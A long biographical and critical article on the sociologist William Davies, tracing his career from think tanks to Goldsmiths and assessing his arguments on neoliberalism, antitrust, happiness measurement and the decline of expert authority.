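# William Davies, political economist and writer on knowledge and power

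## Education, university posts and journalism

William Davies (born 1976) is an English sociologist and political economist. Political economy is the study of how economic life and political power shape each other. Davies studies how prices, statistics, measured feelings and digital data come to hold authority over people, and what happens when people stop accepting that authority. His staff page at Goldsmiths, University of London, describes his subject as the political use of expert knowledge in neoliberal societies. Expert knowledge here means specialist knowledge that governments and the public accept as a basis for decisions. Neoliberalism is a contested term, which Davies uses for the state-backed attempt to replace political judgement with economic evaluation. He worked at Goldsmiths from 2014 to 2026 and wrote for newspapers and literary reviews throughout that time.

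Davies studied social and political sciences at Cambridge from 1995 to 1998 and took a master's degree in modern European philosophy at Essex the year after. He began a doctorate in sociology at Goldsmiths in 2005 and finished it in 2009. These dates come from his own CV, which lists no posts before 2009. The evidence for the years between Essex and the doctorate is mostly the reports he wrote for think tanks, the earliest of which appeared in 2003. It is unclear what he did straight after Essex.

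### Think tanks, 2003 to 2005

Davies started out writing about the internet. According to the author's note in *Modernising with Purpose* (2005), he first worked at the Work Foundation, where he studied communities and new media for a project called iSociety. He then moved to the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, and ran its programme on digital society and media. He also kept a weblog called Potlatch, presumably named after the Pacific Northwest ritual in which people destroyed their own property to make a gift no rival could return.

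His 2003 report for the Work Foundation, *You Don't Know Me, But...*, dealt with "social software", which then meant weblogs, business networking tools and community sites. According to Management Issues' *Virtual communities are getting real*, Davies argued that such tools could connect online and offline life. He thought most British people wanted the internet to serve the lives they already had rather than give them a separate virtual one. Perks (2003), in *Computing communities*, was unimpressed and read the report as telling people who had little trust in one another to start trusting technology.

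That paraphrase is hostile, but it identifies a real weakness in the argument, which leaves unclear whether software can create trust or only works where trust already exists. Two years later, in *Modernising with Purpose*, Davies leaned towards the second view. He wrote that service firms gain little from computers until managers and staff trust each other enough to decentralise decisions. He was even firmer about government, arguing that strong legal checks, together with public education in how they work, were the only way to win people over to digital change.

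The 2005 book came out of a public consultation and about twenty seminars and conferences held over a year, with BT and two IT firms as the main sponsors. In it, Davies accepted productivity and national competitive advantage as sensible goals, which reads oddly beside his later work, where he studied the talk of competitiveness itself. He also welcomed an official efficiency review for finally giving online public services a credible purpose. But he complained that ministers asked how to innovate and seldom why. In his view, futurists guessed at what was coming and advocates of "evidence-based policy" measured what had already happened, while the political decision in between was overlooked. He made the same complaint throughout all his later work.

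### The doctorate and three intellectual debts

The thesis was called "Competition & Competitiveness: A Cultural Political Economy". Scott Lash and Michael Keith supervised it, and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science, paid for it. Davies told Stephen Dunne in *The limits of neoliberalism* (2015) that almost nobody in the policy world could oppose competitiveness without looking irrational or futile, and that he wanted to know where an idea gets that kind of authority.

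Davies interviewed economic policy makers and experts in Brussels and Washington, who kept distinguishing the Chicago School (the free-market economists around the University of Chicago) from the German "ordoliberals", who want the state to enforce a competitive order. To be taken seriously, he had to read a good deal of the history of competition economics. He also had a theoretical reason to read it. The French sociologist Michel Callon holds that economics is "performative", meaning that it helps to make the economy it describes. If Callon is right, a sociologist has to listen to what economists actually argue.

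Davies names three thinkers as the main sources of his approach:

- **Max Weber**, the German sociologist who died in 1920: people need moral reasons, and not only self-interest, to give themselves to capitalism.
- **Luc Boltanski**, a French sociologist: economic arguments are also claims about what is fair and who is worthy, and a researcher can study how such claims win consent.
- **Michel Foucault**, the French philosopher and historian: neoliberals prize the market because it makes people compete, and so produces winners and losers, where older liberals prized it as a place of equal exchange.

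Boltanski seems to have mattered most to Davies's method. Davies told Caspar Henderson in *The best books on Moral Economy* that *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, which Boltanski wrote with Eve Chiapello, was a huge inspiration for his thesis and first book. Boltanski and Chiapello argue that capitalism survives by absorbing its critics. In the 1960s artists and students attacked the conformity of the big corporation, and firms eventually responded with looser, more creative workplaces, while the older demand for equality and security went unmet. Davies also took from Boltanski the idea of "violence" as acting without having to explain oneself. A manager who just tells someone to get out is violent in this sense, whereas one who dismisses them over a failed audit has given a reason they can dispute.

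Drawing on Boltanski and Foucault carries some risk for Davies on the left. Some Marxists think Boltanski makes capitalism look acceptable, and Davies worried that readers would find him guilty by association, since he too looks for the appeals to justice buried in technocratic language. Foucault's critics go further and accuse Foucault of endorsing neoliberalism. Davies replied, in the interview with Dunne, that describing a system without condemning it is part of good social science. He added that neoliberals want to put certain institutions, such as independent central banks, beyond debate, and that Foucault proposed nothing of the sort. That seems a sufficient answer to the charge of endorsement, but it does less to address another worry, which Davies raised himself, that a book made of ideas and discourses may seem to lack hard realism.

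### University posts and the Political Economy Research Centre

Davies was a research fellow at Oxford's Institute for Science, Innovation and Society from 2009 to 2011, then spent a year as academic director of the university's Centre for Mutual and Employee-owned Business. He also wrote policy reports alongside his university work. CUSP's *Prof Will Davies* lists *Reinventing the Firm* (2009), for the think tank Demos, and two later reports on employee ownership and co-operatives. He was an assistant professor in Warwick's Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies from 2012 to 2014, then moved to Goldsmiths, where he headed the politics department in 2023-24.

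It is less clear when Davies became a professor. His CV lists the whole period from 2014 to 2026 under "Professor", but that is probably just the last title he held. Social Europe's *William Davies*, an early author biography, describes him as a senior lecturer at Goldsmiths, and the Centre for Investigative Journalism's *William Davies*, which accompanies an October 2018 panel, lists him as Reader in Political Economy, a rank just below professor. He may well have been promoted between late 2018 and 2020, because Verso's *William Davies* calls him Professor but does not mention the book Verso published for him in 2020.

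The Political Economy Research Centre (PERC) opened in October 2014 in the politics department, alongside a new degree in politics, philosophy and economics. Goldsmiths' *About the Political Economy Research Centre* describes its purpose as reviving political economy in its original sense, as a critical study of capitalism open to several disciplines. The centre challenged an orthodox economics that had cut itself off from history and politics. Its agenda also included the public standing of economic experts and Callon's question about what economics does to the economy. The economist Ann Pettifor chaired its advisory board, whose members included the novelist James Meek and several professors.

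Accounts differ on who ran PERC. Davies's CV lists him as "Founder and Director", and IPPR's *Professor Will Davies* also lists him as "director". Goldsmiths' pages list two co-directors, Davies and Aeron Davis, a professor of media, and its *PERC People* page adds Johnna Montgomerie as deputy director. Co-director is the safer description, certainly for the early years. The speaker biography for Davies's talk *Reflex and Retribution* (2026) still uses it, but that text repeats his staff page, including a stray "I am", so it is poor evidence of who ran the centre by then. None of these sources rules out that Davies founded it.

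The centre officially launched in March 2015, shortly before a general election. The programme at Goldsmiths included a two-day workshop on the "so-called" recovery of the British economy, followed by a public lecture by the economist Ha-Joon Chang on what economics could learn from science fiction. The recovery theme continued in a seminar series with the Sheffield Political Economy Research Institute. PERC's *ESRC seminar series from recovery to discovery* argues that talking of one recovery silences some people's experience, because national income can grow during a cost-of-living crisis when losses and gains fall unevenly. It adds that women carried a particularly heavy share of the burden.

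Davies's longest research commitment has been to the Centre for Understanding Sustainable Prosperity (CUSP), an ESRC centre at the University of Surrey in which PERC is a partner. He has been a co-investigator since 2016 and leads its work on meaning and the moral framing of the good life. This focus follows from Weber. Davies argued to Henderson that better incentives and accounting could deal with climate change if it were purely an economic problem, but that people prove their worth, to themselves and others, through consumption and displays of wealth. His CUSP working papers therefore cover subjects that economists seldom touch, including utopia and what prosperity means beyond a person's own death.

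Davies became emeritus professor at Goldsmiths in 2026. He is now a fellow of the Open Society Foundation, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics and a contributing editor of the *London Review of Books*. In 2026 Goldsmiths was going through its third major restructure since 2019, with £22 million of cuts, according to Times Higher Education's *Staff fear ‘death spiral’ as Goldsmiths restructures again* (2026). Times Higher Education's *New v-c seeks to turn around Goldsmiths as record strike drags on* (2026) reports that industrial action there had lasted 130 days by mid-October.

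### Journalism

Davies writes long essays for the *London Review of Books*, many of them starting from a book under review. The magazine's page on him lists 37 pieces, including three published between March and July 2026: one on tactical voting after a by-election, one on Anton Jäger's *Hyperpolitics*, and one on the economic thinking of the Labour politician Andy Burnham. For the *New Statesman* he has mostly written review essays about political change, such as one on two histories of the protest movements of the 2010s.

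Davies writes short comment pieces on the news, book reviews and reported "long reads" for the *Guardian*. The comment pieces have covered the Conservative government's attack on "rip-off" degrees, and one long read described how Conservative policy brought universities close to ruin. The *New York Times* has published his opinion articles explaining British politics to readers abroad. One from 2018, which he lists on his blog, grouped Boris Johnson and Donald Trump under the heading of "radical incompetence".

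His Substack newsletter is the quickest and most combative of these outlets. Davies published *On Left paranoia* (2026) there in August, during a furious argument over how newspapers had treated an academic who had since died. He rebuked his own side for imagining a coordinated plot. He defended sociology as the only real protection against paranoia, because it can explain how people come to suffer without anyone intending it. He asserts this large claim for the discipline more than he argues for it.

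Ideas move both ways between Davies's journalism and his scholarship, though his arguments often appear first in a newspaper or review. On his blog he filed his 2018 *New York Times* article under the phrase "revenge of sovereignty on government", and three years later the phrase became the title of a paper in *Theory, Culture & Society*. He expanded a 2023 lecture for the *London Review of Books* into a journal article on "reaction value" the next year, and a book on the theme is forthcoming.

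### Books

- ***The Limits of Neoliberalism*** (2014, reissued with a new introduction in 2016) grew out of the doctorate and treats competition as a source of political authority.
- ***The Happiness Industry*** (2015) is about governments and businesses that measure and sell wellbeing.
- ***Go Home? The Politics of Immigration Controversies*** (2017), written with Hannah Jones and others, came out of an ESRC project that followed the dispute over the Home Office's immigration campaigns as it unfolded in 2013 and 2014.
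- ***Economic Science Fictions*** (2018), a collection that Davies edited, takes up the theme of Chang's launch lecture, that fiction can help people imagine an economy arranged differently.
- ***Nervous States*** (2018) asks why feeling has gained so much force in politics.
- ***This Is Not Normal*** (2020) is about the collapse of liberal Britain and includes several of his *London Review of Books* essays.
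- ***Unprecedented? How Covid-19 Revealed the Politics of Our Economy*** (2022), with Sahil Jai Dutta, Nick Taylor and Martina Tazzioli, reads the pandemic as an event that exposed political choices inside the economy.
- ***The Reaction Economy*** is due from Princeton University Press in spring 2027 and concerns life among screens that collect people's responses.
- ***Capitalism After Liberalism*** is under contract with Zone Books, and Davies expects to deliver the manuscript in summer 2027.

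## How economics and happiness measurement came to settle political questions

In *The Limits of Neoliberalism*, Davies widens the question behind his doctorate from the authority of competitiveness to the authority of the state. He told the sociologist Nicholas Gane (*In Conversation*, 2013) that supporters of competitiveness also argued for public spending on broadband and city spaces, so they were not simply asking the state to do less. In the book, he argues that such a state no longer appeals to a shared idea of the good to justify why people should obey it, and appeals to economics instead.

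### The argument of *The Limits of Neoliberalism*

Davies starts from neoliberal thinkers' distrust of political language. Words like "justice" and "the common good" mean different things to different people, and the Chicago economist Milton Friedman thought that people could ultimately only fight over such values. A price is a single number that lets strangers coordinate without agreeing on anything, or even speaking. In *The Limits of Neoliberalism*, Davies therefore defines neoliberalism as "the pursuit of the disenchantment of politics by economics". "Disenchantment" is Weber's word for what science and bureaucracy do to the world when they turn qualities into quantities. The definition extends well beyond markets to league tables and audits, which also replace argument with measurement.

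Neoliberalism in Davies's account differs from the free-market liberalism of the Victorians, who thought of the market as a separate sphere that the state should leave alone. Davies opens *The Neoliberal State* (2016) with the economic historian Karl Polanyi's complaint that this Victorian picture blinded people to what governments do in economic life. The neoliberals of the 1930s lived among giant corporations, welfare programmes and national statistics, and did not share that view. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek regarded laissez-faire as only one way of applying liberal principles. The neoliberals wanted an active state that would remake institutions, including itself, so that economists could measure them. A government can therefore spend heavily and still be neoliberal in Davies's sense. He told Dunne that New Labour's tax credits and free childcare were neoliberal in this way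 because they picked people up and sent them back into the labour market.

Competition became the test of worth because it gives a reason for unequal results. Davies told Dunne that nobody plays football in order to draw. If the contest was fair, the winner has earned the prize. In *Populism and the Limits of Neoliberalism*, Davies (2017) argued that, by the same logic, the loser has earned the defeat. A former mining region then looks less worthy as well as unlucky. He compared this with television talent shows, which find one winner through a long series of humiliations. The justification depends on people believing the contest is fair, which becomes harder as parents pass their advantages on to their children.

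The meaning of a fair contest also changed. Germany's ordoliberals and early Chicago economists such as Henry Simons wanted the law to break up monopolies. From the 1950s the Chicago School came to think that a large firm which crushed its rivals might simply be the best. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had already lent support to this view by portraying the entrepreneur as a heroic, born leader. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School then applied business strategy to countries, and advised presidents and prime ministers to run the nation like a company looking for investors. Davies thinks Porter's ideas are thin but takes their influence seriously, because they gave anxious leaders something to act on. Phelan, in *Neoliberal Reason and the Displacement of Politics*, identifies this move from justifying markets to justifying business as a key step in Davies's history.

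The last premise is that economics cannot justify its own authority. An economist can calculate which of two policies is more efficient, but no calculation shows that efficiency ought to decide the matter, or that anyone must obey the result. Even the economist's neutrality rests on strict professional norms. Davies argues that the authority of economics depends on sovereignty, the state's final power to decide and enforce. Neoliberals therefore depend on the sovereignty they hoped to replace. The logic is sound, but neoliberals are a special case only because they promised to do without politics. The same logic applies to central planners and public health officials, who cannot derive their right to rule from their data either.

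### How Chicago economists changed US antitrust law

Davies's best evidence comes from antitrust, the body of US law against monopolies and cartels. According to *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*, Congress made a political choice when it passed these laws, and set lasting rules for the whole economy. Judges once enforced them in that spirit. In 1966 the Supreme Court stopped a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5% of local sales, largely because small grocers were disappearing. It also treated some business practices as illegal whatever their effects in a particular case. Davies says that judges under this older approach asked whether a company had behaved justly, and considered its intentions and the norms of the trade.

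The challenge came from the University of Chicago's law school, where the economist Aaron Director arrived in 1946. The turning point for Davies was Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", which Coase's future colleagues debated at Director's house. Friedman and others there still believed that governments should restrain dominant firms. Coase's reasoning made that harder to defend:

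1. Regulators who protect a small firm from a big one impose a cost on the big one, and that cost counts too.
2. Regulators make mistakes, which are also costly.
3. So is the legal process itself.

On this reasoning, a merger that costs small shops $4 million and saves a chain $10 million is a gain, even if the shopkeepers are never compensated. Chicago economists added that a monopoly does little lasting harm as long as nothing stops a rival from entering the market. Davies told Gane that, in their view, anyone who dislikes Apple's dominance is free to set up another Apple.

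Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor and later a judge, became the movement's leading figure in the 1970s. The Supreme Court followed in 1977, when it dropped its outright ban on manufacturers restricting where dealers could resell their goods and told courts to examine the effects of such restrictions instead. Stones, in *The Chicago School and the Formal Rule of Law*, describes the same general change from fixed prohibitions to analysis of particular conduct.

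Judges now asked whether conduct was efficient, and the evidence that mattered was its effect as measured by economists. Davies calls the economists' new power "quasi-judicial" because they had a large say in what counted as relevant evidence. Economists inside the antitrust agencies gained authority, as did judges trained in Chicago ideas. A shopkeeper's complaint of unfair treatment no longer made sense in the language of antitrust. Phelan sees the same indifference to monopoly in New Zealand, where the competition regulator tolerated dominant firms if no formal barrier kept rivals out.

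Davies (2010) argues in *Economics and the "nonsense" of law* that economists brought about this change by persuading lawyers that their own moral assumptions were nonsense, not by overturning economic orthodoxy. This makes antitrust a good case for his thesis, because the statutes remained law while the lawyers who interpreted them lost confidence in their own way of reasoning.

The slogan about replacing judgement oversimplifies what happened, though. As Stones's account implies, the older law often applied a flat rule, while the newer law required courts to look closely at each case. Judges still exercised judgement, but in terms that economists set. A defender of Chicago could also say that the efficiency test protects shoppers from courts that keep expensive shops in business. Davies could reply that preferring shoppers to shopkeepers is itself a political choice, which is true but does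 not make it a bad choice.

### The bank rescues and the return of sovereignty

In 2008 governments spent enormous sums to save banks that the market would have destroyed. Davies argues that the rescues exposed neoliberalism's long-standing dependence on the state. They should have ended neoliberalism if it meant leaving markets alone. The sociologist Bob Jessop, in a discussion of the book with Davies (*The limits of neo-liberalism*), thought one of its important points was that only a sovereign state could have carried out such exceptional measures, even though they broke market principles. Davies calls what followed "contingent neoliberalism", a system that survives from one rescue to the next with no principle to justify it.

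According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review*, Davies was most puzzled by why the system kept its power after losing its justification. He told Dunne that this was partly because policy makers had no alternative ready of the kind Friedman had offered in the 1970s, and because existing arrangements are hard to undo. He doubted, for example, that anyone could remove private firms from the National Health Service overnight without harming patients.

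The rescues fit the theory but are a weak test of it, because states rescued banks long before neoliberalism and few economists would deny that markets need a state in an emergency. Davies also did his research between 2007 and 2010, too early to see much of what came next.

He returned to the problem after Brexit and Donald Trump's first election. Davies (2021), in *The Revenge of Sovereignty on Government*, borrows Foucault's distinction between government and sovereignty. "Government" means managing a population. Officials collect statistics, intervene no more than they need to, and judge a policy by whether people become healthier or richer. "Sovereignty" means power over a territory, including the power to punish and kill. A sovereign acts partly to show that it can, and its law has to be obeyed because it is the law.

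In 2014 Davies presented neoliberalism mainly as the triumph of economic calculation over politics. In 2021 he argued that neoliberals had undermined both kinds of power. They used calculation to weaken elected states, but they also weakened the idea of a population whose risks the state should share, by making individuals responsible for their own unemployment or illness. They also quietly moved sovereign power to bodies that looked merely technical. His main example is the central bank. In 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, calmed the euro crisis by announcing that the bank would do "whatever it takes", which worked because investors believed the bank's power had no limit.

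Davies argues that few people noticed before 2008 that central bankers had this power. Once they did, politicians could demand it back for "the people". He therefore thinks right-wing populism grew out of neoliberalism, whereas many commentators saw it as a revolt against neoliberalism. He adds that populists in office seldom challenged financial markets or technology companies, and often made deals with them. This account improves on the earlier thesis, which did not easily explain why voters would reject economic advice so openly.

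The article is weaker on austerity, the cuts to public spending that followed the crisis. Davies says governments imposed austerity because "it must be", without regard to its effects, and he links it to rising death rates in Britain and France from 2011. But he also says they justified it with a false promise of prosperity, so ministers may have been wrong about its effects rather than indifferent to them. Davies could reply that ministers carried on after the promise had failed, but he would need evidence of what they believed, and he offers none. He also cites the rise in deaths among middle-aged white Americans, but that rise began around the turn of the century, so the crisis cannot have started it.

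### Is "neoliberalism" too broad a word?

By this point "neoliberalism" covers New Labour's childcare, Chicago antitrust, talent shows, bank rescues and Trump. Critics say that a term this elastic explains nothing. In response, Davies (2016) suggests in *The New Neoliberalism* that the concept's inconsistency may capture something real about the system, but he concedes that it is problematic to attribute government actions in 1985, 2001 and 2016 to the same overall logic. He therefore divides the history into three periods: a combative period of fighting socialism, a normative period of spreading competition as a general rule, and a punitive period after 2008.

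Jessop makes a friendlier version of the same complaint. He warns that studying particular conventions so closely risks missing the larger picture, but credits Davies with a way to avoid this, since "competition" is vague enough to justify different things in different places. That vagueness is a good explanation of why politicians found the slogan useful, but it doesn't excuse vagueness in the theory. Davies's definition is most useful in the antitrust case, where he can name the people who gained authority and the question they changed. It explains much less about talent shows, which plenty of societies might enjoy for other reasons.

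### From Bentham to the wellbeing scheme

*The Happiness Industry* (2015) extends this history to the measurement of people's feelings. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, founded utilitarianism, the doctrine that acts and laws should be judged by the pleasure and pain they cause. He dismissed natural rights as nonsense nearly two centuries before the Chicago economists challenged the lawyers. He thought a government could base its decisions on feeling instead, provided somebody could measure it. Davies singles out two of the measures Bentham considered, money and the pulse, and much of the book follows what later experts did with one or the other.

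In the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons treated the mind as a kind of balance that weighs pleasure against pain, so that what someone will pay for a thing indicates the pleasure they expect from it. Later economists still studied people's choices but dropped the psychology behind them. For Friedman's generation, a moral conviction and a taste for ice cream were both "preferences", and Davies thinks this erased the difference between believing something is right and merely wanting it.

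Psychologists focused on the body. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, held that psychology should study only visible behaviour, with the aim of predicting and controlling it. He later went to work in advertising. A favourable review on the website Berfrois highlights Davies's remark that today's neuromarketing, which looks for buying impulses in the brain, makes Watson seem "positively innocent". Managers also took an interest in happiness, because unhappy staff work less and take more sick leave. Firms therefore came to offer mindfulness classes, resilience training and wellness apps.

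Davies's main objection is that these schemes leave out the causes of unhappiness. Someone may be miserable because their hours are unpredictable or because they have no say at work. An employer that measures only the misery can treat the complaint as a symptom, offering breathing exercises and leaving the rota as it is. Davies saw the same problem in how unemployment is treated. He told Dunne that a person who follows all the Job Centre's advice, applies for hundreds of jobs and still fails cannot carry all the blame, and that mental illness is a likely result. He would rather give people more power over their work, which fits his earlier reports on employee ownership.

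The economist Richard Layard's work is the hardest case for this argument. Layard used happiness research to show how much misery depression and anxiety cause, and he campaigned for the health service to offer free talking therapy. In 2008 the government launched a national programme in England along the lines he had proposed. It offered public treatment to people who could not have afforded private therapy, and happiness measurement helped to secure it. Davies could reply that Layard succeeded largely because he promised the Treasury savings as patients went back to work, and that therapy treats the person but leaves the job unchanged. Both points are fair, but a depressed person needs help before anyone reforms the labour market, and a government could do both.

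Happiness data can also be evidence against bad conditions. Economists have repeatedly found that losing a job hurts people far more than the lost income explains, which is an argument for protecting jobs. Davies himself relies on similar figures in *The Limits of Neoliberalism* when he calls "epidemics" of depression and anxiety an indictment of competitive societies, since detecting an epidemic requires counting cases. His criticism therefore applies better to who acts on the numbers, and how, than to measurement itself. Pykett (2022) points in this direction in *Spatialising happiness economics*, urging researchers to turn from subjective to public wellbeing.

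The history is also selective. Davies traces happiness measurement from Bentham to mood apps, but much modern research owes more to Aristotle, who thought a good life meant living well and not only feeling good. In Britain's official wellbeing survey, people rate how worthwhile the things they do are, as well as how happy they felt yesterday. Davies could answer that a score out of ten reduces either question to a quantity. That would defend his criticism of the method, but not his account of its origins.

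### Surveys and real-time mood

Two years later, Davies examined tools that already make the survey look old-fashioned. For *How Are We Now* (2017), he interviewed designers of mood-tracking apps, workplace devices and websites for people with mood disorders, and tried some of the tools himself for several months.

In a life-satisfaction survey, people look over their lives and rate them from 1 to 10. Economists can then measure how happiness varies with income and use the result to put a cash value on a public good. Psychologists distrust the method because memory is unreliable and the question itself affects what people think about. When asked about divorce, for example, people tend to report how it felt to get divorced rather than how it feels to be divorced.

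Researchers have therefore tried to record feelings as they happen. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure. From the 1970s psychologists used diaries and pagers to prompt people during the day, and smartphones made this easy. These methods produce real-time data, meaning information captured continuously from behaviour, bodies or screens. But someone absorbed in an activity is not rating it, and a questionnaire breaks their concentration.

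Designers got round this by asking people to do very little. Dubai's government installed touchscreens with a happy, a neutral and an unhappy face, which people could tap as they passed. Davies argues that people pressing a button show only whether they value something, not how much, as they would in a survey. He compares this with Hayek's account of prices, in which a trader needs to know only that screws are harder to get, not why. The machine stores each reaction, and the judging happens later.

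One company's device invited employees to press a smiling or frowning face on their way out of work. Davies asked its developer what would stop one person from pressing the button repeatedly. The developer did not mind, and thought the repeated presses might be informative. A survey researcher would discard such answers, but with this device an employee can press the frown ten times to express stronger dissatisfaction, though not to explain what is wrong.

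The tools also change the moods they record. One developer told Davies that he felt someone cared when his app asked how he was, even though he had programmed it to ask. Some designers encouraged users to share their moods so that friends would check on them, while others kept the data private because they thought an audience would make people less honest. The tools are meant both to comfort users and to measure their moods, and these aims can conflict.

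Davies's most important point is that with real-time data, one group often supplies the reactions and a smaller group studies the results on a dashboard. He exempts most personal mood apps, whose users can look at their own charts. In a survey, the person answering at least makes the judgement, even if an official uses it. Davies's evidence on real-time data is limited because he interviewed the people who built the devices and not the employees who pressed the buttons. Some workers may like being asked, and others may press the smiley face because their boss is watching.

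Even the button requires someone to press it, but in *The political economy of pulse* Davies turned to tracking that relies on sleeping, breathing and walking. Nobody can stop doing these things for long, so the monitoring can run day and night. Taking the pulse, Bentham's other measure, no longer requires a doctor.

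## Why facts and experts lost authority

In *Nervous States* (2018), Davies asks why many people stopped accepting what experts told them and came to rely on feeling instead. The title refers both to anxious individuals and to governments on constant alert. Speed, which appealed to designers of mood trackers, is central to his answer because he thinks news and politics now depend on it too.

### The false alarm at Oxford Circus

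The book's opening pages, which appeared separately as *On the Madness of Crowds in the Global Age of Terror*, describe a Friday afternoon in November 2017 when people began calling the police about gunshots at Oxford Circus, a busy Underground station in central London. Armed police arrived within six minutes. The singer Olly Murs, who was in the Selfridges department store, told his 8 million Twitter followers to get out because of gunshots. The *Daily Mail* found a ten-day-old tweet about a lorry stopped on a pavement and reported that a lorry had driven into pedestrians. Shoppers ran both into and out of Selfridges.

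About an hour after the evacuation, the police announced that they had found no suspects, no sign of shots and no casualties. Nine people needed hospital treatment for injuries from the panic. The only violence anyone had seen was a scuffle between two men who had bumped into each other on a crowded platform.

Davies thinks the crowd's reaction was sensible, because the tiny odds of dying in a terrorist attack in London are no help to someone surrounded by people screaming. But each person who runs gives the next person a reason to run. Davies argues that phones and social media create the same pressure to respond at once in settings where nobody is in physical danger, such as financial markets, friendships and work. People under that pressure rely on sensation and emotion, and a peaceful situation can become dangerous because enough people feel that it is.

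The Oxford Circus panic is weaker evidence about digital media than it looks. In 1943, long before smartphones, 173 people died in a crush on the stairs of Bethnal Green Underground station, in east London, after unfamiliar anti-aircraft fire frightened a crowd heading for shelter. The rumour at Oxford Circus was also corrected quite quickly. The police issued a statement within about an hour, and trains were soon running. A rumour that outlived its correction would have supported the argument better, since a political falsehood, unlike a stampede, can last for years.

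### From shared facts to fast intelligence

Davies traces the authority of facts to two distinctions that European thinkers and states drew in the mid-seventeenth century, one between mind and body and the other between war and peace. The French philosopher René Descartes distrusted physical sensation and relied on reason. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that the state existed to end the mutual fear that drives people to violence. In the same period, groups of merchants and gentlemen adopted strict rules for reporting what they saw, using numbers and public records to prevent exaggeration. The best known of these scientific societies, the Royal Society, began meeting in London in 1660.

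The two distinctions supported each other. Enemies can both accept a fact if the person reporting it has kept personal feeling out of it and has no stake in the quarrel. Davies therefore sees objectivity as a way of keeping the peace as well as a way of finding things out. Statistics and economics still keep the peace when they give people with little in common something to agree on, but they can do so only if the public believes that certain professions and institutions stand outside politics.

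War calls for a different sort of knowledge. A commander needs to know where the enemy is before the enemy moves, so a rough guess now is more useful than an exact report next week. Commanders also keep what they know secret and try to mislead the other side. The French Revolution had shown the power of popular feeling, and Napoleon used that feeling to mobilise ordinary people on a huge scale, so morale had to be managed. Aerial bombing later brought civilians into the fighting, and governments had to watch the public mood and detect incoming aircraft in time to respond. Davies traces the digital computer and the internet to this kind of military anxiety.

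Markets also reward speed. In Hayek's account, a trader gains by acting on a price before anyone has established the reason for it. Davies thinks Silicon Valley brought the military's emphasis on speed into civilian life through search engines and social networks. He says experts produce facts, while Google and Twitter offer trends. A trend shows which way things are moving, which is useful even when people can't agree on what has happened.

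This history works better as a contrast between two ideals than as a record of what states did. William Petty, a founding member of the Royal Society who coined the term "political arithmetic", made his name in the 1650s by surveying land in Ireland that the English government had confiscated and meant to give to its soldiers and creditors. His slow, careful survey served a conquest, so statistics were useful to one side in a war well before the invention of the computer.

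Davies's second explanation is inequality, which has little to do with speed. As inequality grew in the West, experts' figures stopped describing many people's lives, and the divisions extended beyond income to health, life expectancy and physical pain. He finds the deepest pessimism among people whose bodies are ageing faster and hurting more. Inequality helps to explain who turned away from experts, while speed helps to explain what they turned to. Slowing down the news would not reduce these inequalities, so the two problems call for different remedies.

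### Official statistics and data analytics

In an early 2017 *Guardian* essay, "How statistics lost their power – and why we should fear what comes next", Davies (2017) contrasts official statistics with the data analytics that companies run on their customers.

A statistics office defines what it will count before it starts counting. To measure unemployment, for instance, it defines an unemployed person as someone without a job who has recently looked for one and could start soon. It then surveys a sample of households and publishes both the definition and the result. An opposition politician can use the figure against the government, and a campaigner can object that the definition leaves out people who have given up looking.

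Data analytics usually works the other way round. A platform, a digital service that hosts what users do and profits from recording and steering it, first collects data on whatever people click, watch or buy. Software then looks for patterns and groups users who behave alike. Nobody needs to have thought of a group beforehand, and it may have no name. The company can sell advertising aimed at the group's members, who never learn that they belong to it.

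This matters for democracy because people need a common description of their society to argue about it. Unlike people in an unnamed cluster, "the unemployed" can recognise themselves in a published category and make demands. In *Nervous States*, Davies worries that the public has come to rely on fast services whose public status is unclear. A political campaign that buys access to such clusters can also tell each group something different, and the rest of the electorate may never hear it.

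However, the contrast conflates how fast data are with whether they are public. During the pandemic the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces most of Britain's official figures, began publishing frequent indicators that drew on card payments and other commercial records. Such data can serve public debate if someone publishes them and explains how they were made. The objection is therefore strongest against private ownership and secrecy, and a law could address both.

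### *This Is Not Normal* and Britain after 2016

*This Is Not Normal* (2020) collects Davies's essays on Britain from 2016 to 2020. The publisher's summary, which appears in CUSP's *This is Not Normal* (2020), lists the institutions whose standing had been shaken: political parties, the mainstream media, public experts and officials. "Liberal" here broadly describes institutions that ask people of every party to trust them because they follow rules that do not depend on who is winning.

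Verso's *This Is Not Normal* names four causes: the 2008 financial crash, the failure of Britain's neoliberal project, the end of empire, and changes in technology and communications. The first two follow from Davies's earlier work, because a state that justifies itself by economic results has little other justification when those results stop. The change in communications then gave opponents of parties and broadcasters a direct route to the public. A reviewer quoted on Davies's page for the book also credits him with the point that people who have spent years trashing norms cannot convincingly defend them later. This would help explain why appeals to "normality" achieved so little after the referendum.

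Some of the distrust was earned. The book covers the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in a London tower block in 2017, and the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants. People who lost faith in officials after these events were responding to what officials had done, and slower media would not have changed that.

"Collapse" is too strong a word for the whole period. In September 2019 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament was unlawful, and MPs returned the next day. The Brexit Party came first in the European election in May 2019 but won no seats in the general election that December. However, it later became Reform UK, now a serious electoral force, so Davies was right to treat the disruption as more than a temporary dispute over Brexit. Sean Kippin, in LSE Review of Books,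 thought the book was exceptionally good on the deeper roots of Britain's crises and found its ending surprisingly optimistic.

Davies's more recent essays are less hopeful and more concerned with money. In May 2026 he reviewed *Hyperpolitics*, by the historian Anton Jäger, for the London Review of Books. Jäger distinguishes interest in politics from membership of organisations such as parties and unions. Both were high between the world wars. By the 1950s interest had faded while membership stayed strong, and by the 1990s both were low. Since 2016 interest has surged but membership has not recovered, so outrage spreads fast and changes very little. Jäger calls this condition hyperpolitics.

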